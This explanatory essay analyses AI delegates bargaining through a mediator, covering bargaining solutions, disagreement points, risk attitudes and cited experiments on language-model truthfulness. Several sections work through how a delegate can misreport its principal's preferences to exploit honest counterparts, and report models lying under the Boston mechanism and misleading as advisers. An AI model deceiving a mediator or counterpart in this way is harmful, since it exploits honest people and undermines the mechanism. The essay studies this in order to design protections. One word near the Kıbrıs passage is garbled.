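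DiGiovanni suggests that such agents might divide, for example, computing power, legal settlements or the rules for a successor AI that they train jointly. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, but the agents can still fail to agree. If one agent locks in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, both carry out whatever they committed to do in that case.

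*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) offers a model for estimating what commitment is worth. Two parties announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each party either sticks to its own or backs down, and backing down carries a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. If neither backs down, they try again later, and both dislike the delay. As the penalties grow very large, the result approaches one of Kalai's proportional solutions, in which the ratio of the parties' gains depends on their patience and on the ratio of their penalties. In the simplest version, if both are equally patient but one faces twice the penalty for backing down, that party gets two thirds of the gains. Difficulty in backing down, a weakness in ordinary life, is therefore an advantage in this model, and the developer of a delegate could build it in.

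A mediator removes announced demands, but a party can still influence the outcome by making a commitment that changes what its delegate honestly reports. Suppose the bike's seller signs a contract to pay a stranger $1,000 if the bike sells for less than $70. The seller now prefers no sale to a price of $69, and the delegate truthfully says so. Among the prices that remain acceptable, $70 has the largest product of gains, so the Nash solution moves from $55 to $70. If the buyer also signs a similar contract against paying more than $40, there is no sale.

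The mediator could disregard obligations that a party took on only to influence the result. It would have to find out when and why the party took on each one, and a delegate's training may be harder to investigate than a signed contract. DiGiovanni also mentions a more helpful commitment, which is to write strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model's published specification, where outsiders can audit them.

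### When there is no natural disagreement point

Carla and Dan know what happens if they fail to agree, but the result of failing to agree is much less clear when a mediator sets one AI system's objective for millions of people. Perhaps nobody would build the system, or its developer would choose the objective, or rival groups would each build their own.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face the same gap in another setting. They consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as parties to a Nash bargain, giving more probable theories more influence. The theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. But the formula needs a disagreement point, and a theory that would lose little from disagreement has a stronger position.

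One of their examples is a grant-maker with four applications. The numbers show how two moral theories value them.

| Project | Theory that counts all sentient animals | Theory that counts only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

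Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates for the disagreement point. It could be an outside fact, such as what happens if the grant-maker does nothing. It could combine each theory's worst result, taken either from all the options or only from the efficient ones. Or it could be the average result under a random dictator, with more probable theories more likely to be chosen. If both theories are equally probable and doing nothing is worth 0 to each, the Nash solution is as follows.

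| Disagreement point | Its value to the two theories | What the Nash solution selects |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Worst efficient result for each | 10, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Worst result of any kind for each | −50, 0 | Cash |
| Random dictator | 15, 5 | Disease eradication with a 78% chance, leaflets with a 22% chance |

In the third row, the migraine project determines the outcome although neither theory would choose it. Its presence on the list makes disagreement look terrible for the theory that counts animals, which benefits the other theory. Anyone who could add options to the list could exploit this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to consider only efficient results.

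Each of the other candidate disagreement points has its own bias. The status quo favours people who are already comfortable, because waiting harms them less. A random dictator favours a group whose favourite outcome is awful for everyone else, because that outcome lowers what the others can expect from the lottery. The worst efficient results work reasonably well here, but with only two options, the Nash solution for that disagreement point is the same as the random dictator's lottery.

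A badly chosen disagreement point can even give a tiny minority control. Suppose 99% of people prefer plan A and 1% prefer plan B. The minority is indifferent between plan A and no agreement. The majority thinks B is only a little worse than A but that no agreement would be a disaster, with the gap between B and no agreement a hundred times the gap between A and B. A condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that the Nash solution then selects plan B. If failing to agree on an AI system's objective meant a dangerous race to build rival systems, a few people who did not mind the race could get their way in the same manner.

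Where no natural disagreement point exists, the choice of one strongly influences the outcome. People would have to agree on it before they knew which objective it would favour.

### Why caution usually costs something

A person is risk-averse if they prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. This preference is part of their utility function, so an honest delegate has to report it.

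In the tariff negotiation, a tariff of t was worth 1 − t to the Union and t to the candidate, and both formulas chose ½. Kıbrıs also considers a risk-averse candidate whose utility is √t. To this candidate, a coin toss between a tariff of 0 and a tariff of 1 is worth ½, the same as a certain tariff of ¼. The Union's preferences are unchanged, and disagreement is still worth 0 to both.

The Nash solution now maximises

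(1 − t) × √t,

which is largest when 1 − t = 2t, so the tariff falls to ⅓. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each side could get at most 1, so the mediator looks for the tariff at which 1 − t = √t. This is about 0.38. The candidate wanted a high tariff and gets a lower one under both formulas because it dislikes gambles.

Kıbrıs credits Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) with proving the general result that, under both solutions, a party gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In the tariff example, the cautious candidate's risk aversion has the same effect under the Nash formula as cutting its bargaining weight from ½ to ⅓.

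This is strange, because the final tariff involves no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, trace the problem to the standard theory of utility, which uses one curve to represent both a dislike of gambles and the declining value of extra money. They replace it with Menahem Yaari's theory, in which people value every extra dollar equally but adjust the probabilities, for example by treating a 50% chance as if it were 25%. If two such people divide a sum of money and both are risk-averse, the Nash solution no longer depends on how risk-averse they are. If both enjoy risk, the agreement is a lottery, and becoming more cautious increases a person's share.

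The difference matters for a delegate that measures utility by asking about gambles. Imagine one candidate with a utility of √t and another who values tariffs at face value but treats every probability p as p². Offered a certain tariff or a gamble between the best and worst tariffs, both would always make the same choice. The delegate would report √t for both, and the Nash mediator would set the tariff at ⅓. For the second candidate, Volij and Winter's approach gives ½.

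Caution can also help a bargainer under the standard theory. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that the usual result can fail when the agreement is a gamble that might leave someone worse off than disagreement would. A more cautious party then needs better terms to accept the risk.

For example, suppose Carla and Dan can start a venture with a 50% chance of success. Success would bring $100 to divide, and failure would cost Dan $20. If both are neutral about risk, the Nash solution gives Dan $60 of the $100. If a dollar lost matters twice as much to Dan as a dollar gained, it gives him $70.

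Osborne analysed haggling as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in, and found that one party's greater risk aversion can make its opponent worse off. A mediator may therefore penalise cautious people in disputes where haggling would not.

### A person's own position, or power?

The case for letting fallbacks and attitudes to risk affect the outcome is that the mediator was only supposed to remove the delegates' influence. Dan's fallback and his attitude to risk are his own, whichever AI system represents him. He would reject an offer of less than $40. If the agreement includes a lottery, a mediator that ignored attitudes to risk might give a cautious person a gamble they would hate.

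The case against counting attitudes to risk as bargaining strength is clearest when caution comes from poverty. Suppose Carla and Dan again divide $100, and each gets nothing if they disagree. Dan is rich and values every dollar equally. Carla values each 1% increase in her savings equally. If she has $100 in savings, the Nash solution gives her about $45. If she has only $10, it gives her about $34. She gets less because she needs the money more, even though Dan's delegate had no chance to haggle.

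By these arguments, the mediator should guarantee each party at least the value of its real alternative, but ignore threats made only to hurt the other side. Attitudes to risk should count when the agreement is risky, but the argument for counting them is much weaker when the agreement is a guaranteed sum of money. The mediator could instead count every dollar equally and give Carla and Dan $50 each, but it would have to give up scale invariance, at least for such cases.

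Researchers could test part of this disagreement by repeating Anthropic's employee market with a mediator, giving the same people strong delegates in one run and weak ones in another. Each delegate would look for alternatives and interview its person about risk before reporting to the mediator. If stronger delegates regularly found better fallbacks, or reported utility functions that earned their people more, negotiating skill would still affect the results, but through preparation instead of haggling. If the reports were much the same, the remaining advantages would come from the people themselves.

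Whether those advantages are fair would still depend on the dispute. Few people would mind if a bike buyer saved $10 because another shop had the same model. With wages or rent, one side often cannot afford to go without a deal. In those cases, a law could set the disagreement point for everyone, for instance with a standard contract that applies if talks fail.

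## What happens when some delegates report strategically and others honestly

When Carla had only $10 in savings, the Nash solution gave her about $34 of the $100, because her delegate honestly reported that each extra dollar mattered less to her than the one before. If the delegate had claimed that Carla valued every dollar equally, she would have received $50. The harm from such lies depends on whether the other side tells them too.

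### Two equally good liars

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyses the simplest case, in which two people divide a single good, such as money, and the Nash mediator accepts only reports of risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences. Both people want more of the good, so a delegate can lie only about its person's attitude to risk.

Suppose the first delegate reports a utility of xᵃ for a share x, and the second reports (1 − x)ᵇ for the rest. The exponents lie between 0 and 1, and a lower one means more caution. The mediator maximises xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ, which gives the first party a share of

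x = a/(a + b).

This share rises with a, whatever the other side reports, so the first delegate should claim that a is 1. The second should likewise claim that b is 1, and each party then gets half. In the tariff negotiation, the cautious candidate's honest report of √t led to a tariff of ⅓. If it had reported t instead, the tariff would have been ½.

A delegate needs no skill to tell this lie, since the same claim is best against every opponent. If every delegate makes that claim, the reports contain no information, and the mediator could divide the good in half without collecting them.

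But *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) shows that the result depends on the ban on risk-loving reports. In its example, one party is as cautious as the candidate and the other is neutral about risk. Honest reports give the cautious party a third of everything, and lying under the ban gives it half. Without the ban, its share could be anywhere from a quarter to a half, and whichever party can commit to a report first gets the end of that range it prefers. Both parties may also claim too much, and then a coin toss decides who gets everything. Gómez concludes that bargaining ability would matter much more without the ban. A mediator can impose the ban because it decides which reports to accept, but it would have to reject honest reports from people who enjoy risk.

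With several goods, delegates can also lie about which ones their people want. Suppose Eva and Finn inherit ten acres of field and ten acres of forest, and neither gets anything until they agree. Eva values an acre of field at 3 and an acre of forest at 1. Finn values an acre of field at 1 and an acre of forest at 2. This table gives their true gains under the Nash solution for several pairs of reports.

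| What the delegates report | Eva's gain | Finn's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 30 | 20 |
| Eva's delegate copies Finn's values, Finn's is honest | 32.5 | 15 |
| Finn's delegate copies Eva's values, Eva's is honest | 20 | 23.3 |
| Each copies the other's values | 10 | 10 |
| Both claim that every acre is worth the same | 30 | 20 |

A delegate tells the fixed-pie lie when it reports the other side's values as its own. This gets it a better deal if the other delegate is honest. If both delegates lie this way, the mediator gives Eva the forest and Finn the field, a very bad outcome for both because each gets the land the other values more.

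The last row is an equilibrium because neither delegate can do better by changing its report alone. The two reports are identical, so many divisions tie, and we assume the delegates can break the tie by asking for the same one. The Nash solution always gives each party at least half of what it says the whole estate is worth. If Finn's delegate claims all acres are equal, Finn must therefore get at least ten. Eva can then get at most ten, and the best ten for her are the field. By the same reasoning, Finn can do no better than the forest.

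Finn's report works like a price list for Eva, and hers works like one for him. The outcome is what they would get in a market where both had the same amount of play money and an acre of either kind cost the same. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) proved that when two people divide goods, every equal-income market outcome for their true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of misreporting. The proof covers a class of formulas that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

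*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extений this to people who bring their own goods to the negotiation. It also shows that when two people trade private goods and both delegates report a fixed value for each unit of each good, every equilibrium leads to a market outcome. A mediator could therefore accept only reports of that kind. With more than two people, the result also assumes that everyone prefers having some of every good to going without one. The result can fail when people bargain over a shared project and how to split its cost. In one of the paper's examples, both sides would agree to change the equilibrium project.

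These results are the best argument against the claim that misreporting ruins the mediator. Equally skilled liars can end up with a sensible division, and Eva and Finn get exactly what they would have got by reporting honestly. But the incomes are equal only when the parties own the goods jointly. In a barter like Bill and Jack's, each man's income would be the market value of his own goods. The delegates also have to settle on the same prices, and the fourth row of the table shows what can happen if they don't.

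### One liar and one honest delegate

The defence fails when only one side lies. Suppose a buyer's limit v and a seller's limit c, in thousands of dollars, are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each delegate knows only its own person's limit. The mediator arranges a sale if the buyer's reported limit is at least the seller's, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. Both formulas give this price if the parties value every dollar equally.

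**When both delegates report honestly**, the expected total gain is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, because the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's half the time, and then by ⅓ on average. The price splits the gain equally, so each side expects 1/12.

**Strategic buyer, honest seller.** If the buyer's delegate reports b, a sale happens when the seller's limit is below b, which has probability b. The seller's limit is then b/2 on average, so the average price is halfway between b/2 and b, or 3b/4. The buyer's expected gain is

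b(v − 3b/4),

which is largest when b is 2v/3. At that report the buyer expects v²/3. The average of v² is ⅓, so across all possible limits the buyer expects 1/9. The seller gains b/4 on average from a sale, and therefore expects b²/4, or v²/9. Across all limits that is 1/27.

**Both strategic.** Suppose the lowest limit that any seller's delegate reports is m. The same calculation then gives a best report for the buyer of 2v/3 + m/3. If the highest report from any buyer's delegate is M, the seller's best report is 2c/3 + M/3. A buyer with a limit of 1 reports the most, so M = 2/3 + m/3. A seller with a limit of 0 reports the least, so m = M/3. These two equations give M = ¾ and m = ¼, and the reports are

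2v/3 + 1/12 for the buyer and 2c/3 + 1/4 for the seller.

A sale now happens only if v is at least ¼ more than c. The gap g between the limits has probability density 1 − g, so the expected total gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from ¼ to 1, which is 9/64. By symmetry, each side expects 9/128.

| Buyer's delegate | Seller's delegate | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
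| Honest | Honest | 1/12 ($83) | 1/12 ($83) | 50% |
| Strategic | Honest | 1/9 ($111) | 1/27 ($37) | 33% |
| Strategic | Strategic | 9/128 ($70) | 9/128 ($70) | 28% |

The buyer's delegate takes three quarters of the gains that remain by reporting two thirds of the buyer's true limit. The honest seller expects $37, compared with $83 if the buyer were also honest. GPT-5 took about 60% when it haggled with business students over a price. The settings are different, but a sealed report to a mediator can be a more effective way to exploit someone than a conversation.

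Any good student and most current language models could do this calculation, so two delegates may differ more in their willingness to lie than in their ability to work out which lie to tell.

A mediator can protect honest people by doing the shading itself, as the revelation principle suggests. It would ask for true limits, arrange a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, and set the price at (v + c)/3 + 1/6, as if two strategic delegates had reported. Neither side then gains by lying if the other is honest, and the seller expects $70 instead of $37. This is Myerson and Satterthwaite's best mechanism without a subsidy, but it loses about 16% of the gains that two honest people would have made under the simpler rule. The mediator would also need to know how likely each limit is, which would be hard to establish for a second-hand bike.

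The equilibrium above is one of many, including one in which strategic parties never trade. *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) reports that people in earlier laboratory experiments with uniformly distributed limits typically behaved much as the equilibrium above predicts.

### Do honest parties make the others greedier?

Honest traders never spoil a worthwhile sale by exaggerating, but their presence may tempt strategic traders to exaggerate more. Possajennikov and Saran designed an example in which this temptation affects efficiency. The seller's cost is 10 or 70, the buyer's value is 30 or 90, and the price is again halfway between the reports. If everyone is strategic, there is an equilibrium in which every worthwhile sale goes through. Sellers with a cost of 10 and buyers with a value of 30 report 30, while sellers with a cost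 of 70 and buyers with a value of 90 report 70.

Now suppose a few sellers honestly ask for their cost of 10, while strategic sellers ask for 30. A buyer with a value of 30 gains nothing from buying from a strategic seller. By bidding 10 instead of 30, the buyer loses only those sales and gains 20 instead of 10 from an honest seller. The buyer therefore bids less, and the efficient equilibrium disappears however few sellers are honest.

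They tested this on 272 students, who each traded for 40 rounds. In some sessions, the students knew that they had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always reported honestly. This made no significant difference to how much they exaggerated. Sellers with low costs and buyers with high values misstated their limits by about 26 on average, with or without the computers. The others had less to gain from lying and misstated theirs by only about 4. Sales between students were equally frequent in both kinds of session.

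So the feared increase in greed did not appear, at least among students. They mostly repeated what they had done before, but adjusted somewhat towards what would have given them the best result. A delegate that can compute its best report may adjust much more.

In some sessions, the students had to state their "cost" or "value" instead of naming a price, under otherwise identical rules. Among those with less to gain from lying, the share of honest reports rose from 24% to 36%. A mediator that asks for true preferences may therefore get more honesty from some people, which makes them easier to exploit if the formula allows it.

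### Limited losses, and a lost school place

Honest people have more protection when nobody can walk away. Velez (2015), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market*, studied rules that divide objects and money so that the result matches an equal-income market. Strategic people take advantage of honest ones by coordinating on the market outcomes that suit them. But these are still market outcomes for everyone's true preferences, and honest people usually get more than they could have guaranteed themselves.

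For example, suppose two flatmates have to decide who gets the only large room and how much to pay the other. The room is worth $100 a month to Greta and $60 to Hugo. Greta should get it, and neither would envy the other if she paid Hugo anything from $30 to $50. If only Greta's delegate is strategic, she can pay $30 by claiming the room is worth barely more than $60 to her. If only Hugo's delegate is strategic, he can get nearly $50. Being honest costs at most $20 here, and Hugo always gets at least half of what the room is worth to him.

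A badly designed rule can hurt honest people much more. The Boston mechanism, which the city traditionally used to assign children to public schools, fills places in order of families' stated choices, and each assignment is final. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez pointed out that this mechanism puts honest families at a disadvantage to strategic ones.

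In a simple example, three schools have one place each. The Adams, Brown and Clark families all like North best, then South, then East. The Adamses have priority at North and the Browns at South. If all three report honestly, the Adamses get North, the Browns get South and the Clarks get East. If the Clarks instead put South first, they get it in the first round because no other family put it first. The Browns apply to North, lose to the Adamses, and find South already full. They end up at East, despite having priority at South.

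Deferred acceptance, an alternative mechanism, fixes this by keeping every place provisional until the end. When the Browns apply to South, they displace the Clarks because they have higher priority there. The Clarks therefore gain nothing by reporting strategically, and the Browns can report honestly without losing out.

Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas, as under the Boston mechanism, a participant can gain by misreporting in the right way, and one who trusts the instructions and reports honestly does worse as a result.

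### What language models do

Language models seem to tell the truth when that is in their interest and often lie when it isn't. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism but were mostly honest under four others. Under deferred acceptance, where honesty is optimal, the models were truthful 95% of the time in two markets taken from an experiment in which people were truthful about 55% of the time. Under a mechanism where participants choose in random order, the models were truthful at least 99% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in other experiments. The models sometimes mentioned a mechanism's name and its best strategy in their reasoning, although neither was in the prompts.

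The pattern had exceptions. Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time under a more complicated strategyproof mechanism in which participants trade their priorities. Across all five mechanisms, the models also misreported slightly more often when the prompt described a labour market instead of a school or nursery.

Erdogan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the buyer and seller example. Three buyers and three sellers, all played by copies of one model, each submitted a sealed price, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. When the models knew only how the others ranked, they came close to the largest possible total gain, with Grok 4.7 achieving 97% of it and Claude Opus 5.5 achieving 95%. When they knew everyone's exact values, these figures fell to 62% and 64%. Every model's sellers asked for more above their costs, and nearly every model's buyers offered less, so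 many worthwhile sales failed.

In all four models tested with the exact values given to only one side, sellers got a larger share of the gains when they had the values and a smaller share when the buyers did. A delegate that knows more about the other side can therefore take more from it without any conversation.

Some models exaggerate in such a simple way that others could correct for it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers who know a number and want the listener to act on a slightly higher one. In theory, such an adviser should give vague answers. Without hints, the models stated the true number plus exactly their bias, which a listener who knew the bias could subtract. When told how many vague categories the theoretical answer contained, the strongest reasoning model worked out the right ones for 84% to 99% of its messages, while models without reasoning never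 did. The models therefore differed sharply in their ability to mislead well, though none used it unprompted. Vagueness would not have earned them more in this test, so they may behave differently where it does.

A delegate can also misreport by mistake, even under a strategyproof rule. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in a strategyproof auction with values from $0 to $49. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 too little on average and Gemma 3 bid $5.30 too little, with some bids off by $10 to $20. When the price rose step by step and the model only had to say whether to stay in, Gemma's average error fell to $0.30. A short explanation of why honesty was safe cut the error in school rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%, but prompts to think about the opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. More capable models were already close to truthful. A mediator can therefore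 prevent much of this kind of error with a simple interface, provided its rule makes honesty safe.

### Honest but wrong

An honest delegate can only report what it believes its person wants. In the buyer and seller example, suppose the buyer's report is accurate and the seller's delegate reports r when the seller's true limit is c. The seller then expects

(1 − r) × ((1 + 3r)/4 − c).

If the delegate's error is equally likely to be e too high or e too low, it costs the seller ¾e² on average, as long as c is not close to 0 or 1. An error of $100 therefore costs $7.50 per negotiation and an error of $200 costs $30, compared with the $83 that an accurate delegate would earn on average. The $30 loss is about two thirds of what a strategic opponent would cost the seller.

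Some evidence on how accurate delegates are likely to be comes from digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from more than 500 answers per person, which predicted 71.7% of further answers correctly. This was about 88% of the accuracy that people achieved in predicting their own answers, which they do not always repeat. Twins built from interviews and surveys reached a similar 86% on questions from a large social survey. But in a test of consumer choices in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins predicted fewer than 60% correctly. Delegates in Anthropic's book-trading experiment were about as accurate at ranking pairs of books after a five-minute chat, though guessing would not necessarily score the same in both tests.

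A delegate with little information about its person may default to what people usually want. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) finds that when language-model agents choose on people's behalf, the choices are less distinctive and less varied than the people's own. This is especially harmful in bargaining, because many of the gains come from differences in taste.

Suppose Eva's and Finn's delegates both honestly but wrongly report that their person likes field and forest equally. Two skilled liars would make the same reports in equilibrium, but these delegates don't know which land to ask for. If the mediator breaks the tie by giving each person half the field and half the forest, Eva's gain falls from 30 to 20 and Finn's from 20 to 15. If only Eva's delegate is wrong and swaps her values for field and forest, the Nash solution gives her 7.5 acres of forest. Her gain falls to 7.5, and Finn's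 falls to 15 even though his own delegate made no mistake.

People with unusual tastes have the most to lose from such errors, and they may never find out. Standard measures of negotiating performance would not reveal the problem either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can close every deal and still fail in its duties to the person it represents. Its 1,764 pairs of scenarios test whether agents respect that person's instructions, consent and private information.

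Using a mediator makes accurate reports more important in one way, because a negotiating delegate can check a concrete offer with its person before accepting it. The mediator could allow the same check by showing each person the proposed agreement. But a person who can then correct the report can also use the proposal to work out a more advantageous false one.

### The experiment that would settle it

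Project Deal measured the advantage of having a better model when delegates haggle. To find out whether a mediator removes that advantage, researchers need to test the same pairs of models on the same disputes, both negotiating directly and reporting to a mediator.

Experimenters could pay participants according to private tables that give a value to every possible agreement, so that the experimenters know everyone's true preferences. A strong model would represent one participant and a weak model the other. The models would then swap sides and repeat the dispute. The skill gap is how much more a participant gets with the strong model than with the weak one, as a percentage of the largest possible total gain. In the buyer and seller example, swapping a strategic delegate for an honest one produces a gap of $74 out of $167, or 44%. A 60–40 split in favour of the stronger model would produce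 a gap of 20% if the agreement achieved the largest possible total gain.

The reporting half needs four versions, because delegates can differ in both honesty and accuracy.

| | Delegate receives the true table | Delegate has to interview the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Must report what it believes | The gap should be zero | The gap comes from accuracy |
| May report whatever pays best | The gap comes from misreporting | Both sources are present |

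The top left version checks that the software works. The bottom right version is closest to real use, so researchers should compare its gap with the gap from haggling. They should also vary what the delegates know about the other side, since that knowledge had a large effect in the sealed-price auctions. They should record the total gains too, because a mediator could shrink the gap just by preventing sales.

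*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) suggests a way to score reports in elections that would also work for delegates' reports to a mediator. A program searches for the most profitable false report, and the researchers compare the model's report with it to distinguish honest reports from miscalculated lies.

Erdogan and colleagues came close to this design. They had four models negotiate in one procedure and submit sealed prices in another, using every mixed pairing and swapping the roles. But the two procedures used different markets, and the published comparisons average over the swap, so they don't show who gained from having the better model. A similar set-up with matched disputes and separate results for each side could measure the gap in both procedures.
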